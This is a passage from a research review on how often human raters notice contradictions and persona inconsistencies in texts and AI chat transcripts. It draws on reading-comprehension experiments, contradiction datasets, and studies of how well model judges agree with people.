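The lowest human scores come from *Lost in Stories* (2026). The researchers had a language model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies in five categories, including plot logic, characterisation and factual detail. Human experts found between 4.5% and 31.5% of the errors, depending on the category. On F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct, the experts scored 0.281 and an automatic checker scored 0.678. The planted errors served as the answer key, so any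 that failed to produce a real inconsistency would unfairly lower the experts' scores. Readers may also disagree about what counts as an error in one of the categories, narrative and style.

These results cast doubt on studies that treat human readers as the reference. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an automatic judge and human readers looked for inconsistencies in 36 generated stories. The judge found four of the five errors on the final human list and reported four others, which the researchers counted as false positives. If these readers overlooked as much as the experts in *Lost in Stories* did, some of those four could be real errors.

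### Readers without a warning

In all of these tests, people knew they were looking for errors. Raters who score conversations for general quality may not be thinking about contradictions at all. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, tested whether a warning makes a difference.

They summarise a 1979 study by Baker in which college students read six short factual passages, each with one deliberate flaw. The flaw was an inconsistent fact, an ambiguous reference or a linking word that made no sense in context. The students expected discussion questions and did not know about the flaws. Baker told them only afterwards that the passages contained confusing sections and asked them to find these, rereading if they wished. They correctly identified 38%. Many had already explained the flaw away or decided that it was too trivial to bother with.

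In the 1981 experiment, 90 students read three-paragraph passages on world history. A computer showed one sentence at a time and let them go back within a paragraph. In some passages, Baker and Anderson had changed one word in the middle paragraph so that it contradicted the rest. In one version, all Moslem industries are privately owned, but in the next sentence the textile industry is wealthy because of government ownership. In another, the paragraph first describes a society in poverty and then lists its flourishing trades. Baker and Anderson warned half of the students that some paragraphs contained conflicting statements and that they would have to answer questions about them.

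When they had finished, all the students saw the middle paragraphs again with the sentences numbered. They had to choose the inconsistent sentence or say there was none. To check the method, 36 students at another university did a similar task on paper. They knew from the start that some paragraphs contained an inconsistency, and they had to explain each choice in writing.

| | Found the false main point | Found the false detail | False alarms on consistent paragraphs |
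|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (90 students) | 66% | 62% | 32% |
| Follow-up (36 students) | 74% | 61% | 73% |

By this stage the students knew what to look for and had only five sentences to search. The false detail conflicted with the sentence just before it. Even so, more than a third of the students in the main experiment failed to pick it out.

Even fewer students noticed during normal reading. Among those who chose the right sentence, 64% said they had noticed the false main point on first reading, and 63% said so for the false detail. If their memories were accurate, about 40% of all students noticed each one on first reading.

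Reading times show that the inconsistencies had some effect on people who never reported them. Students spent an average of 9.2 seconds on the sentence with the false detail and 6.3 seconds on the normal version. But the students who slowed down were no more likely to choose the right sentence afterwards, so a person can apparently hesitate over a sentence without being able to say what is wrong with it.

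The warning had no effect on any measure, including reading times and the share of inconsistencies found. Baker and Anderson suggest that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected a test. If so, the result shows that a warning adds little for careful readers, but a warning might still help a crowdworker who is skimming a long transcript for an overall impression.

The follow-up suggests that asking people to look for errors may lead them to report inconsistencies where there are none. Students detected real inconsistencies about as often as in the main experiment, but they also reported an inconsistency in 73% of the paragraphs that had none. Many objected to claims that conflicted with their own knowledge of history, such as the presence of serfs in early Moslem society. Baker and Anderson are unsure why the two experiments differed so much, but it may be because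 the follow-up required written explanations or drew on different students. A rater who has to justify every judgement may feel a similar pressure to find something.

### Chats that researchers crossed

In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had two strangers in separate rooms exchange typed messages for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people, while another pair discussed a different cartoon. During four 30-second periods, the software swapped partners, so that each person's messages went to someone in the other pair. Nothing on the screen marked the change.

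When the chat ended, the window closed and participants answered questions about how it had gone. They learned only in the last question that some conversations had included messages meant for someone else, and they could earn $3 by correctly saying whether theirs had. By then they could no longer reread the chat.

In the first study, participants looked for colour differences between two copies of the cartoon. In the second, the pair discussed which of the famous people they would most and least like to spend a day with. Each study had 20 participants. Galantucci and Roberts excluded six whose last answer contradicted everything else they had said about the chat.

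| | Said their chat was crossed: crossed chats | Said their chat was crossed: normal chats |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Study 2 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Both | 21 of 34 (61.8%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Galantucci and Roberts compare the 61.8% with a coin toss and find no significant difference. The normal chats, which they ran as a control, are a better baseline. If 30% of people would say "crossed" whatever had happened, about 45% of participants must have noticed something to bring the total to 61.8%. But the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the 61.8% runs from 43.6% to 77.8%, and a gap as large as the one between crossed and normal chats would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

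The errors were fairly obvious. All but three participants in each study received at least one message about a person or object that was not in their cartoon and had not been mentioned before. Of the 26 participants with clear evidence of a crossing, 18 (69%) reported it. When Galantucci and Roberts described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, all 20 expected the listener to notice.

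Four judges who had not taken part then read the transcripts. They knew how the experiment worked, and each sorted ten transcripts per study into crossed and normal. They misclassified 1 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first study and 4 of the 20 from the second. The paper does not give their error rate on normal transcripts, so a tendency to answer "crossed" could have contributed to their success.

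The experiment cannot show whether the judges were better at spotting errors because they read the conversations instead of taking part in them. Participants had to write replies and keep the exchange going, which may have left them less attention for checking whether it made sense. But the judges also knew what to look for before they started, had unlimited time, could compare crossed transcripts with normal ones, and earned double for a perfect score. To isolate the effect of reading, some judges would, like the participants, have to learn about the crossings only afterwards.

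Participants' lapses could still affect AI training data, because some labels come from people who took part in the conversation. The workers who marked contradictions in DECODE's human-bot chats were also writing half of the messages. Unlike the people in the crossed chats, they knew to look for contradictions, but both groups were distracted by having to write messages.

### From these readers to a rater with a chat transcript

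None of these studies asked people to search a conversation with an AI system for planted contradictions, and which study is the closest match depends on the rater's task. ABC-Eval's raters mark every system turn for self-contradiction, so they know which message to examine but not which earlier message might conflict with it. This is easier than searching a ContraDoc document and similar to what DECODE's verifiers did, except that the verifiers had a much better reason to suspect the message in front of them. The results of 27% and 81% are therefore plausible low and high guesses for raters like ABC-Eval's, but the texts differ too much for these figures to be firm limits.

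Raters who choose the better of two conversations have a harder job, because they weigh several qualities and may not be asked about contradictions. In ContraDoc, even people searching only for contradictions missed most of them, so these raters would probably do no better on texts of similar length and difficulty.

A chat can be easier to search than a document because a rater looking for self-contradictions can ignore most of what the user writes and compare the system's messages only with one another. Rosa's conversation has six system messages, which makes 15 pairs to compare. According to Tan and colleagues, the contradictory documents in ContraDoc average 38 sentences, and a document of that length has 703 pairs of sentences. This advantage shrinks as conversations grow. A chat of 60 turns has 435 pairs of system messages, and each message may contain many sentences. No reader checks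 every pair, but the counts suggest how quickly an exhaustive search becomes impractical.

The share of texts that contain a contradiction also matters. It was half in ContraDoc but is much lower in most real conversations. Suppose a rater reads 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a contradiction, and performs exactly as ContraDoc's readers did. The rater would locate about 27 of the contradictions, flag the wrong passage in nine other contradictory transcripts, and flag 120 clean ones. Only 27 of the 156 flags, about 17%, would point to a real contradiction, compared with 20 of 37 in the original test. In practice, a rater who knew that contradictions were rare would probably flag fewer transcripts, which would reduce false alarms but could also lower the detection rate.

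Planted errors also differ from the ones chatbots make. The contradictions in ContraDoc and the plot holes in the story test are clear once somebody points them out, but Sato and colleagues' workers often disagreed about whether language models had contradicted themselves. Raters looking for unclear contradictions would have to find the two passages and then decide whether they conflict, so they might catch a smaller share than these tests suggest.

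## How readers miss a contradiction, and what distance does

To notice that Rosa's roast chicken in turn 8 contradicts her claim in turn 2 that she has never eaten meat, a rater must first have stored that claim in memory. At turn 8, the rater must recall it or have some other reason to scroll up. The rater must then compare the two statements and see that they conflict. Finally, the rater must not explain the conflict away, for instance by deciding that Rosa only meant her favourite dish to serve to guests.

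The chance of catching the error is the product of the chances of getting through each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded:

P(detect) = P(store) × P(return) × P(compare) × P(keep the conflict)

If a rater completes each of the four steps 85% of the time, they catch 0.85⁴, or about 52%, of contradictions. If distance lowers the success rate of the second step alone to 50%, they catch about 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly careful reader could miss half of the contradictions. Most of the evidence on each step comes from psychologists who gave short texts to students and schoolchildren, and none of it comes from people judging chats with AI systems.

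### Storing the earlier statement

In *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?*, Vosniadou, Pearson and Rogers (1988) asked whether children miss inconsistencies because they don't remember both statements or because they don't compare them. In two experiments, with 80 and 30 primary school children, they analysed what the children could recall of the texts. In both, missed inconsistencies were associated more with incomplete recall than with trouble comparing the statements.

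The first experiment also seemed to show that children catch a familiar falsehood more easily than a contradiction between two unfamiliar statements. When the researchers controlled for familiarity in the second experiment, the difference disappeared. A chatbot's invented biography is unfamiliar to raters, so they have no prior knowledge of Rosa to rely on.

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch gave people brief paragraphs containing two contradictory statements. Many readers didn't notice the conflict, and on a later recall test these readers often remembered only one of the statements, or neither. Because the test came after the reading, it doesn't show why a statement was missing. Some readers may never have stored it, and others may have noticed a difficulty and dropped the statement that didn't fit.

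People can also remember both statements and still miss the conflict. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman's 1979 study of schoolchildren, even 12-year-olds judged many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies comprehensible. Yet the children remembered the information well when asked about it, and they could do the reasoning needed to see the problem.

These two studies of children may conflict less than they seem to. Markman's questions prompted the children to retrieve particular facts, and without a prompt a stored fact may not come to mind when it is needed. A child who could answer a question about an early sentence might still leave that sentence out when retelling the text, and might not think of it when reading a later sentence that contradicts it.

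### Bringing it back to mind

According to *Discourse updating*, Richter and Singer's review of research on how readers revise their understanding, a reader can keep only a few ideas active at once and quickly forgets the exact wording of a clause once the next one begins. The reader retains a situation model, a mental picture of the people, places and events in the text. Earlier text becomes available again because each new sentence cues related ideas from memory, usually without deliberate effort.

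The review describes a 1992 experiment by O'Brien and Albrecht in which a story puts a character, Jane, outside the door of her health club. Later the instructor "came in", as though the scene were inside. Readers took longer over that sentence than readers of a version that had put Jane inside. In a 1993 experiment, Albrecht and O'Brien found the same slowdown for Mary, a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger. Adults can therefore bring back a detail from earlier in a story without being asked to look for errors.

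Readers retrieve an earlier detail less well when it is sparsely described, resembles other details, or lies further back in the text. People also remember an object worse after leaving the room it was in than after moving the same distance within one larger room. If a change of topic in a chat has a similar effect, one contradiction could be harder to catch than another that spans the same number of turns. Rosa's chicken comes six turns after her claim about meat, but in between the conversation moves from dinners to the bakery and back.

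Whether readers notice a contradiction also depends on how strongly the later message reminds them of the earlier one. "Roast chicken" is a strong reminder of "never eaten meat", but ground almonds in a list of ingredients are a weaker reminder of a nut allergy.

### Comparing the statements and accepting the conflict

*Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) tested whether readers who have the earlier information also notice when a later sentence conflicts with it. In the first experiment, people read inconsistent sentences more slowly than consistent ones, and the slowing continued into the next sentence. In the second, people judged whether each sentence was consistent with the text and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned the sentences into explicit questions, and people answered equally accurately whether the original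 sentence had been consistent or inconsistent.

Singer and his co-workers conclude that readers in the second experiment overlooked conflicts with information that they knew. In Rosa's case, a rater might accept the remark about chicken but answer correctly when asked whether she eats meat. This is a reason to expect direct questions about a conversation, like the rubric questions described earlier, to get more accurate answers than a general request to judge it.

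Grammar affects how closely readers check a statement. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, played 64 sentences to 32 students and asked whether each was true. Some sentences contradicted common knowledge, for example by claiming that only humans have livers. Students caught an average of 16.0 out of 18 false claims when the claim was in the main clause, but 14.6 when it was in a subordinate clause ("which is an organ found only in humans").

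In a second experiment, 63 students read paragraphs at their own pace and underlined anything false. After a correction for what each student knew, they caught 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. The position of the error made no difference in sentences that joined two main clauses with "and", so the gap can't be explained by people paying less attention to the beginning of a sentence. Students later recognised about 90% of the false statements, wherever they had appeared, so they had read and remembered the subordinate clauses without checking them properly.

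These errors conflicted with general knowledge, not with an earlier passage, so applying the result to self-contradictions is a guess, though a plausible one, because a chatbot's contradictions often come in asides. In turn 8, for example, the chatbot is answering a question about Wednesday's dinner and mentions the chicken as an extra remark.

Errors that nearly fit are also harder to notice. Baker and Wagner describe a 1981 experiment in which researchers asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the story is about Noah. Nobody made that mistake when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

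The last step is accepting that the conflict is real. In Otero and Kintsch's study, some of the readers who didn't report a contradiction had explained it away. Otero and Kintsch simulated these readers with the construction–integration model, Kintsch's theory of reading. As Richter and Singer describe it, a reader first builds a loose network from the ideas in a sentence, related ideas from memory and links to the text so far. Activation then collects in the ideas with the most connections, while poorly connected ideas drop out. Otero and Kintsch reproduced the misses by giving too much weight to the reader's overall interpretation or prior beliefs, so that a statement contradicting the interpretation had little support and lost influence. The simulated reader's processes were otherwise normal.

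Multiple-choice answers from Baker and Anderson's world-history experiment fit this account. After reading a paragraph with an inconsistent word, about a third of the students gave the answer that matched the consistent version, apparently because they had mentally corrected the text or inferred what it should have said. This is sensible with a history book, where an inconsistent word is probably a slip, but a rater who does the same with a chatbot's response mentally corrects an error that the developer wants to know about.

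### Slower reading and reported errors

Many of these experiments measure reading time, because it can reveal a reaction without warning readers that the text contains errors. Reading time is an imperfect measure, though, because people slow down at contradictions they never report and also where there is no contradiction.

Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, filmed third and sixth graders as they read stories one sentence at a time. Both age groups read inconsistent sentences more slowly than normal ones. The sixth graders were more likely to look back at the inconsistent sentence and to report it afterwards. The signs of noticing a problem were not related to one another, so a child who slowed down was not especially likely to say that something was wrong.

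Some of Baker and Anderson's students also hesitated at an inconsistency without reporting it. Records of their key presses show that when the first sentence of a paragraph conflicted with the rest, 31% of students went straight back to it after reading the second sentence, compared with 7.5% when the paragraph was consistent. Of the students who went back and later picked out the right sentence, 94% said they had noticed the problem on first reading, compared with 64% of everyone who picked out the right sentence. Going back to check seems to be a surer sign of awareness than reading slowly, although most students who read an inconsistent paragraph did not go back.

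Readers can also slow down over a text that makes sense. In a variation of the cheeseburger experiment, the story explains that Mary used to be a vegetarian but no longer is. Richter and Singer report that readers still took longer over her order than when she had always loved junk food, apparently because the outdated fact came back to mind. In a later experiment, this delay disappeared when the story also explained that her doctor had advised the change.

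*The process and product of coherence monitoring in young readers* compared 85 sixth graders who spoke one language with 94 who also spoke Spanish, and recorded their reading times and their judgements of whether each text made sense. Reading patterns differed between texts in which the children reported an inconsistency and texts in which they didn't. Reading time is therefore some evidence of detection, but a study of distance that measures only reading time can't give a detection rate.

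### Longer texts with the same gap

Contradictions could be harder to find when the two statements are farther apart or when the whole text is longer. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein isolated the effect of length in *The illusion of knowing* (1982) by making the contradictory sentences the last two in every text. One text reports frequent swings in Americans' political opinions and then offers an explanation for "this stability".

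The researchers told 94 students that the texts could contain contradictions and asked them to find these, write down the numbers of the two sentences and explain how they conflicted. A practice text showed them what to look for. Half read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. For the text on political opinions, the introduction added about 140 words. Every student read two texts with a contradiction and one without. They read at their own pace with the full text in front of them.

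Glenberg and his co-workers also varied whether the same claim was worded as something the text had already mentioned, with phrases such as "this stability", or as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

| | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found, wording that points back | 42 of 47 (89%) | 30 of 47 (64%) |
| Contradictions found, worded as new information | 32 of 47 (68%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |
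| All contradictions found | 74 of 94 (79%) | 48 of 94 (51%) |
| False alarms on consistent texts, any sentences | 17% | 30% |
| False alarms on consistent texts, last two sentences | 15% | 19% |

Misses rose from 21% to 49% in the longer texts, although the gap between the contradictory sentences did not change. Readers of the longer texts also raised more false alarms, so they were not more cautious about reporting a contradiction. Nor did the misses come from a few careless students. The numbers of students with zero, one or two confident misses were close to what one would expect if every student in a group were equally likely to make one. This check is weak, though, because each student read only two texts.

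The researchers explain the effect of length by the connections a reader tries to make. In a one-paragraph text, the last sentence can connect to little except the sentence before it, so the reader notices the conflict. Introductory paragraphs offer other ideas to connect it to. A chat offers even more, and the latest message usually answers the user's last question, so a rater can easily connect those two without checking whether the message is consistent with the rest of the chat.

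Other explanations are possible, such as tiredness or a faster pace. Glenberg and colleagues also caution that the effect may depend on the reader's goal. Their students expected true-or-false questions. Students who expected an essay question might have used the introduction to organise what followed and found more contradictions.

Wording mattered almost as much as length. Readers found 77% of the contradictions that referred back to the previous sentence and 53% of those presented as new information. A phrase like "this stability" makes the reader look back for the stability and find swings in opinion instead. Chatbots often state a contradictory fact as if it were new. When Rosa mentions her phone, for example, nothing in the sentence prompts the rater to ask whether she has one.

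The students' confidence was little guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding from 1 to 4. In the three-paragraph texts, 40 of the 48 ratings from students who found the contradiction were 3 or 4, as were 35 of the 46 ratings from students who missed it. A rater who feels sure that they followed a conversation may still have missed something in it.

Glenberg and colleagues were interested in this false confidence, so their 51% for the worst condition counts only misses by students who felt confident. The full miss rate was 62%. The paper's abstract correctly reports more failures when the wording presents the claim as new, but the summary at the end of the results reports the opposite, with more failures when the wording refers back to earlier text.

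Two earlier, unpublished experiments by the same researchers used a 1,600-word text on visual perception and did not warn students about contradictions. A sentence near the end contradicted something the earlier text implied but never stated. In the first experiment, 92% of 24 students were fairly or very certain that they understood the contradictory passage. In the second, 95% were, and nobody said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed the conflict. The results don't show whether the length of the text, the indirectness of the conflict or the lack of warning mattered most.

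### Wider gaps

Studies of distance usually compare two versions of a short story, one with the contradictory sentence straight after the statement it conflicts with and one with several unrelated sentences in between. In *How do children deal with inconsistencies in text?* (2012), van der Schoot, Reijntjes and van Lieshout gave such stories to fifth and sixth graders. Children with good reading comprehension slowed down at the contradiction in both versions, while those with poor comprehension slowed down only when the sentences were adjacent. These children could evidently compare the statements, so in the separated version they had either not stored the earlier one or not recalled it.

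*Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* (Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues, 2015) used the same design with 192 Dutch children aged 8 to 13. In one story, Steve studies hard for an English test and gets an F, then is very happy and can't wait to tell his parents. In the separated version, four sentences about how the teacher marked the tests come in between. Each child read 32 stories one line at a time, unable to go back and without knowing that some stories were inconsistent.

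How much the children slowed down depended on what the conflict was about. For emotions, as in Steve's case, the slowdown averaged 0.43 standard deviations when the conflicting sentences were adjacent and 0.19 when four sentences separated them. For causes and effects, it was 0.25 when the sentences were adjacent and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when they weren't. (Each figure is the average slowdown divided by how much it varied between children, calculated from the published test statistics.) For conflicts about time or place, the children didn't slow down significantly in either version. A gap of four sentences removed most of the reaction, but these readers were children, and the study didn't measure whether they reported errors.

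Wassenburg and colleagues also gave the stories to 35 university staff and highlighted the two relevant sentences. The adults judged consistency as accurately when these were four sentences apart as when they were adjacent. Sato and colleagues' workers, who also had the earlier statement picked out for them, agreed about as well at a distance of six messages as at two. Distance seems to do little harm to the comparison once someone has found both passages, so it probably affects the earlier steps.

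However, these experiments don't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of length. Adding four sentences between two statements also makes the story four sentences longer, and Glenberg's students missed more contradictions in longer texts even with no gap. The Dutch children read the critical sentence faster in the longer stories, whether it was consistent or not, which may mean they were paying less attention. The adults rated the conflicting information as less important to the story as a whole in the longer versions. Some of the apparent effect of the gap could therefore come from the added length.

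Separating the effect of length from the effect of the gap would require a third version of each story, with the extra sentences placed before the first statement. This version would be as long as the separated one but have the same gap as the adjacent one. If length is the main problem, raters need shorter conversations or more time. If the gap is the main problem, it may be enough to keep the system's earlier claims visible beside the message being judged.

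Some results point the other way. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* (Joseph, Wonnacott and Nation, 2021) tracked the eye movements of children aged 8 to 13. The children reacted to inconsistencies in an experiment that required them to connect ideas across a passage, but not in one that required only local connections. The two experiments used different children and different texts, so they can be compared only loosely. In the study of sixth graders who spoke one or two languages, better word readers' reading times showed a stronger sign of detection when extra sentences were inserted. A wider gap doesn't affect every reader in the same way, and good readers may cope with a few extra sentences.

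### A model that did better at a distance

The only large set of results by distance in the research discussed so far comes from a language model. Li and colleagues labelled each contradiction in ContraDoc by how far apart the conflicting passages were. The table gives the results by distance for the test in which a model had to name the five most suspicious sentences. Picking five sentences at random would include the altered one 16% of the time.

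| Distance between the conflicting passages | Documents | GPT-4 found the altered sentence | GPT-3.5 found the altered sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than four sentences | 155 | 89.0% | 51.0% |
| Up to four sentences | 220 | 63.2% | 38.6% |
| Within one sentence | 73 | 50.7% | 37.0% |

Li and colleagues had expected the opposite. Document length made little difference either. GPT-4 found 64.0% of the contradictions in the shortest documents and 68.1% in the longest, with slightly higher rates for lengths in between.

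Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of contradiction. GPT-4 found 87.7% of contradictions about numbers and 85.1% of simple negations, but only 50.0% of those about emotions, and the types were not evenly spread across distances. These types probably don't explain all of the difference. At most 152 documents involve a number or a negation, so nearly all of them would have to be among the 155 distant cases to bring the average close to 89%. However, one contradiction could have several labels, and some combinations of types might be easier to detect than either type alone.

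Another possible explanation is that, as Li and colleagues point out, a planted sentence can conflict with several places in a document. A sentence that contradicts an article's main fact might clash with the opening, the ending and much in between, giving a model more than one chance to notice it. The distance label may therefore partly reflect how central the contradicted fact was. The same problem would arise in any study that sorts naturally occurring contradictions by distance, whether people or models are looking for them.

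The pattern is weak evidence about human readers because GPT-4 has the whole document in its input when it answers, whereas a person who has reached the last paragraph may have forgotten the first. Li and colleagues cite Otero and Kintsch, among others, for the claim that people have particular trouble noticing contradictions between statements that are far apart, but Otero and Kintsch used brief paragraphs.

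Their human test could provide some direct evidence, because its 75 contradictory documents already have distance labels, but the published results don't separate the readers' answers by distance. If the 75 documents have the same mix as the full dataset, only about 26 contain a distant contradiction, which is enough to reveal a very large effect but not a moderate one.

### How to measure detection by turn distance

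None of the studies discussed so far reports how often humans detect contradictions at different turn distances in chats with an AI system. Existing datasets could supply part of the data needed. ABC-Eval labels self-contradictions, but the label is on the later turn, so someone would have to find the earlier statement behind each one to measure the distance.

Counting reported contradictions by distance would show how far apart the contradictory statements were, but not how often raters catch contradictions at each distance. If raters reported 30 contradictions at a distance of two turns and 10 at a distance of ten, the chatbots may have made fewer distant contradictions, or the raters may have missed more of them.

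The 100 conversations that two people rated offer a partial solution. Researchers could estimate a rater's detection rate by calculating what share of the other rater's confirmed contradictions they also marked, separately for short and long distances. The estimate is too high when both raters tend to miss the same errors. Ana and Ben, the two raters in the earlier example, found the same three errors out of ten, so this method would put Ana's detection rate at 100% instead of 30%. If raters are more likely to miss the same errors at long distances, the method would also underestimate the effect of distance.

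Unlike ABC-Eval, DECODE identifies the earlier messages that a contradiction conflicts with, because its writers marked them. Researchers with access to the individual votes could calculate how often verifiers confirmed contradictions at each distance, as long as they included the dialogues that verifiers rejected. This would measure how well people judge a message they already suspect. It would also have the same problem as ContraDoc's labels, because the writers chose what to contradict and may have chosen different kinds of statement at different distances.

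A new experiment with DECODE's dialogues could avoid both problems. For each dialogue that Nie and colleagues lengthened with a random pair of messages, researchers could make a second version with the same pair inserted before the original statement. The two versions would contain the same words and differ only in the distance between the statement and its contradiction. Inserting more pairs would test longer distances. Raters would not know which message to suspect, and the set would need dialogues of the same lengths without contradictions to measure false alarms.

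Such an experiment could be fairly small. Researchers would need about 290 judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, if every judgement came from a different person and dialogue. The inserted messages come from other conversations and may sound out of place, which could distract raters or lead them to report errors that nobody planted. Both versions would contain the same odd messages, though, so a difference between them would still mostly reflect the gap.

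## Persona inconsistencies, and disagreement over what counts as one

A rater who finds two passages that seem to conflict still has to decide whether they do. This is usually easy for a fact like a kidney donor's age, but a persona also includes tastes, beliefs and moods, which vary even in believable people. People change their minds, exaggerate, and act differently around different people. Two careful raters can therefore notice the same lines and label them differently.

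### Two borderline cases

Suppose Rosa says early in a conversation that after forty years in the bakery she can't look at another cake, and ten turns later mentions eating two slices at her niece's birthday party. One rater takes the first remark literally and marks a self-contradiction. Another takes it as an exaggeration and marks nothing. Rosa's profile doesn't mention cake, so the raters can't use it to resolve their disagreement.

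The other case, from *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), involves a change of behaviour. One language model played a therapist and another played Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager who hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. Henry brushes off the first few questions, but in his fifth reply he admits he is afraid people will find out that he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The model judging the conversation marked this reply as inconsistent with his description. A strict rater would agree, since Henry gave up an old habit within five exchanges. A more lenient rater would point out that the researchers had told the therapist to push past superficial answers, and that Henry's description implies he has feelings to reveal.

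Raters often disagree about remarks like these. For *CEI* (2026), three raters read each of 300 scenarios containing indirect speech, such as sarcasm and mixed signals. All three agreed on only 43. Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 overall and 0.06 for deflection, which Henry uses for most of his session. These raters were judging emotions, not consistency, but a rater has to decide how literally to take a remark before comparing it with another. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), raters had to react as someone else would, such as an elite climber or a person with a rare disease. They disagreed substantially, and the researchers concluded that they had relied on stereotypes. A rater who has never met anyone like Henry may also rely on stereotypes.

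### Consistency as inference between sentences

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of treating persona consistency as natural language inference, in which a person or model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. DECODE's pairwise detector later used the same approach, and *MoCoRP* (2025) lists several systems that use inference to keep chatbots in character.

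Welleck and colleagues define contradiction more loosely than logicians do. Their definition includes pairs of statements "not likely to be said by the same persona", such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor", or looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. Both statements in each pair could be true of one person.

To build the dataset, workers reduced each persona sentence to a simple fact, such as having a dog, and software then paired sentences by rule. Two sentences counted as a contradiction if they named different home towns, favourite foods or previous professions, although a person can have had more than one previous profession. Three people then labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs. Welleck and colleagues kept the 12,376 pairs (75%) for which at least two people agreed with the rule's label. The table shows the results for the contradictions.

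| How the rule made the contradiction | Test pairs | Pairs that people confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a number (three sisters, four sisters) | 1,000 | 881 | 88% |
| Reversed an attitude or possession (likes cooking, dislikes cooking) | 472 | 323 | 68% |
| Changed a detail (short, tall) | 4,228 | 2,837 | 67% |

People confirmed most of the conflicts between numbers but only two thirds of the others. Some of the rejected pairs arose because software matched a line of dialogue to the wrong fact. That doesn't explain all the rejections, because workers assigned the facts in persona sentences by hand, and people still rejected 29% of the changed-detail pairs made from two persona sentences.

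The method also assumes that every contradiction lies in a single pair of sentences. But whether Henry's confession is out of character depends on the questions that led up to it, and comparing his reply with one line of his description leaves those questions out.

### Three automatic measures

Abdulhai and colleagues studied models that simulate people because developers use such models to train and test other systems. These models drift, so a simulated patient with depression may turn cheerful after a single exchange. To measure the drift, they used another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as a judge J that outputs 1 for "consistent" and 0 for "inconsistent". In the table, P is the speaker's description, r_1 to r_T are the speaker's lines, and K is the number of questions.

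| Measure | What the judge compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line consistency | Each line with the description | (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t) |
| Line-to-line consistency | Each line with the speaker's earlier lines | (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t), over all earlier lines i |
| Q&A consistency | The speaker's answers to questions about the persona with the correct answers | Share of matching answers, over T turns and K questions |

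Because the line-to-line score takes a minimum, one conflict is enough to fail a line. For Q&A consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the description, and the simulated speaker answers them as the conversation goes on. This can reveal a change of belief that no single line makes obvious.

One published conversation shows how the measures can miss an error. In his persona description, Ethan grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery, but in the conversation he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge marked that line and the next, about rescuing a hiker from a cliff, as inconsistent, but then passed his account of how he joined the rescue organisation. The judge reads each line without the rest of the conversation, and this account, taken alone, could describe any keen environmentalist.

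Line-to-line consistency has a different weakness. It may not flag Ethan's invented biography, because the biography is consistent with his own earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect this is why two of the three models tested scored lower on prompt-to-line consistency but higher on line-to-line consistency in longer conversations.

The judge also makes plain mistakes. In one lesson, it explained that each of a student's five lines fitted the student's learning style, yet it marked three of them as contradictions. The conversation scored 0.4, although the judge's explanations supported a score of 1.

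### What agreement with people can show

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 30 raters online to check the measures. The survey had 75 questions, 45 about dialogue from three off-the-shelf models and 30 about dialogue from models trained on the measure. For each question, raters saw the speaker's description, the conversation so far and the line to judge, then rated the line's consistency from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counted as consistent. Like DECODE's verifiers, they didn't have to search for a suspicious line. But the study took 30 to 45 minutes, so anyone who answered all 75 questions averaged at most 36 seconds on each, and Ethan's description alone has about 400 words.

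Abdulhai and colleagues report in the text of their paper that two raters agreed 69.16% of the time (kappa 0.063), while the model agreed with raters 76.73% of the time (kappa 0.400). Their tables give different averages of 72.91% (kappa 0.303) between raters and 80.03% (kappa 0.552) between the model and raters. In both versions, the model agrees with raters more than raters agree with one another, and the paper concludes that the model is more reliable than human raters.

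A judge can score a high percentage agreement without reading the lines. Agreement of 69.16% with a kappa of 0.063 implies that raters gave one verdict, presumably "consistent", to roughly 79% of the lines. A judge that called every line consistent would therefore agree with them about 79% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another and slightly more often than the model did. By the tables' figures it would agree 74% of the time, still just above the agreement between people. The model's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows that it did better than such a judge.

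But a higher kappa doesn't make the model right either. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain that a model can seem to outdo people when people's labels are noisy, because if two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, any third answer, even a random one, must match one of them. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference with five human labels each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the model and the human majority. The model's apparent lead came from the pairs people disagreed on. On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, its alpha with them was only 0.83, whereas a model that labelled pairs as they did would score close to 1.

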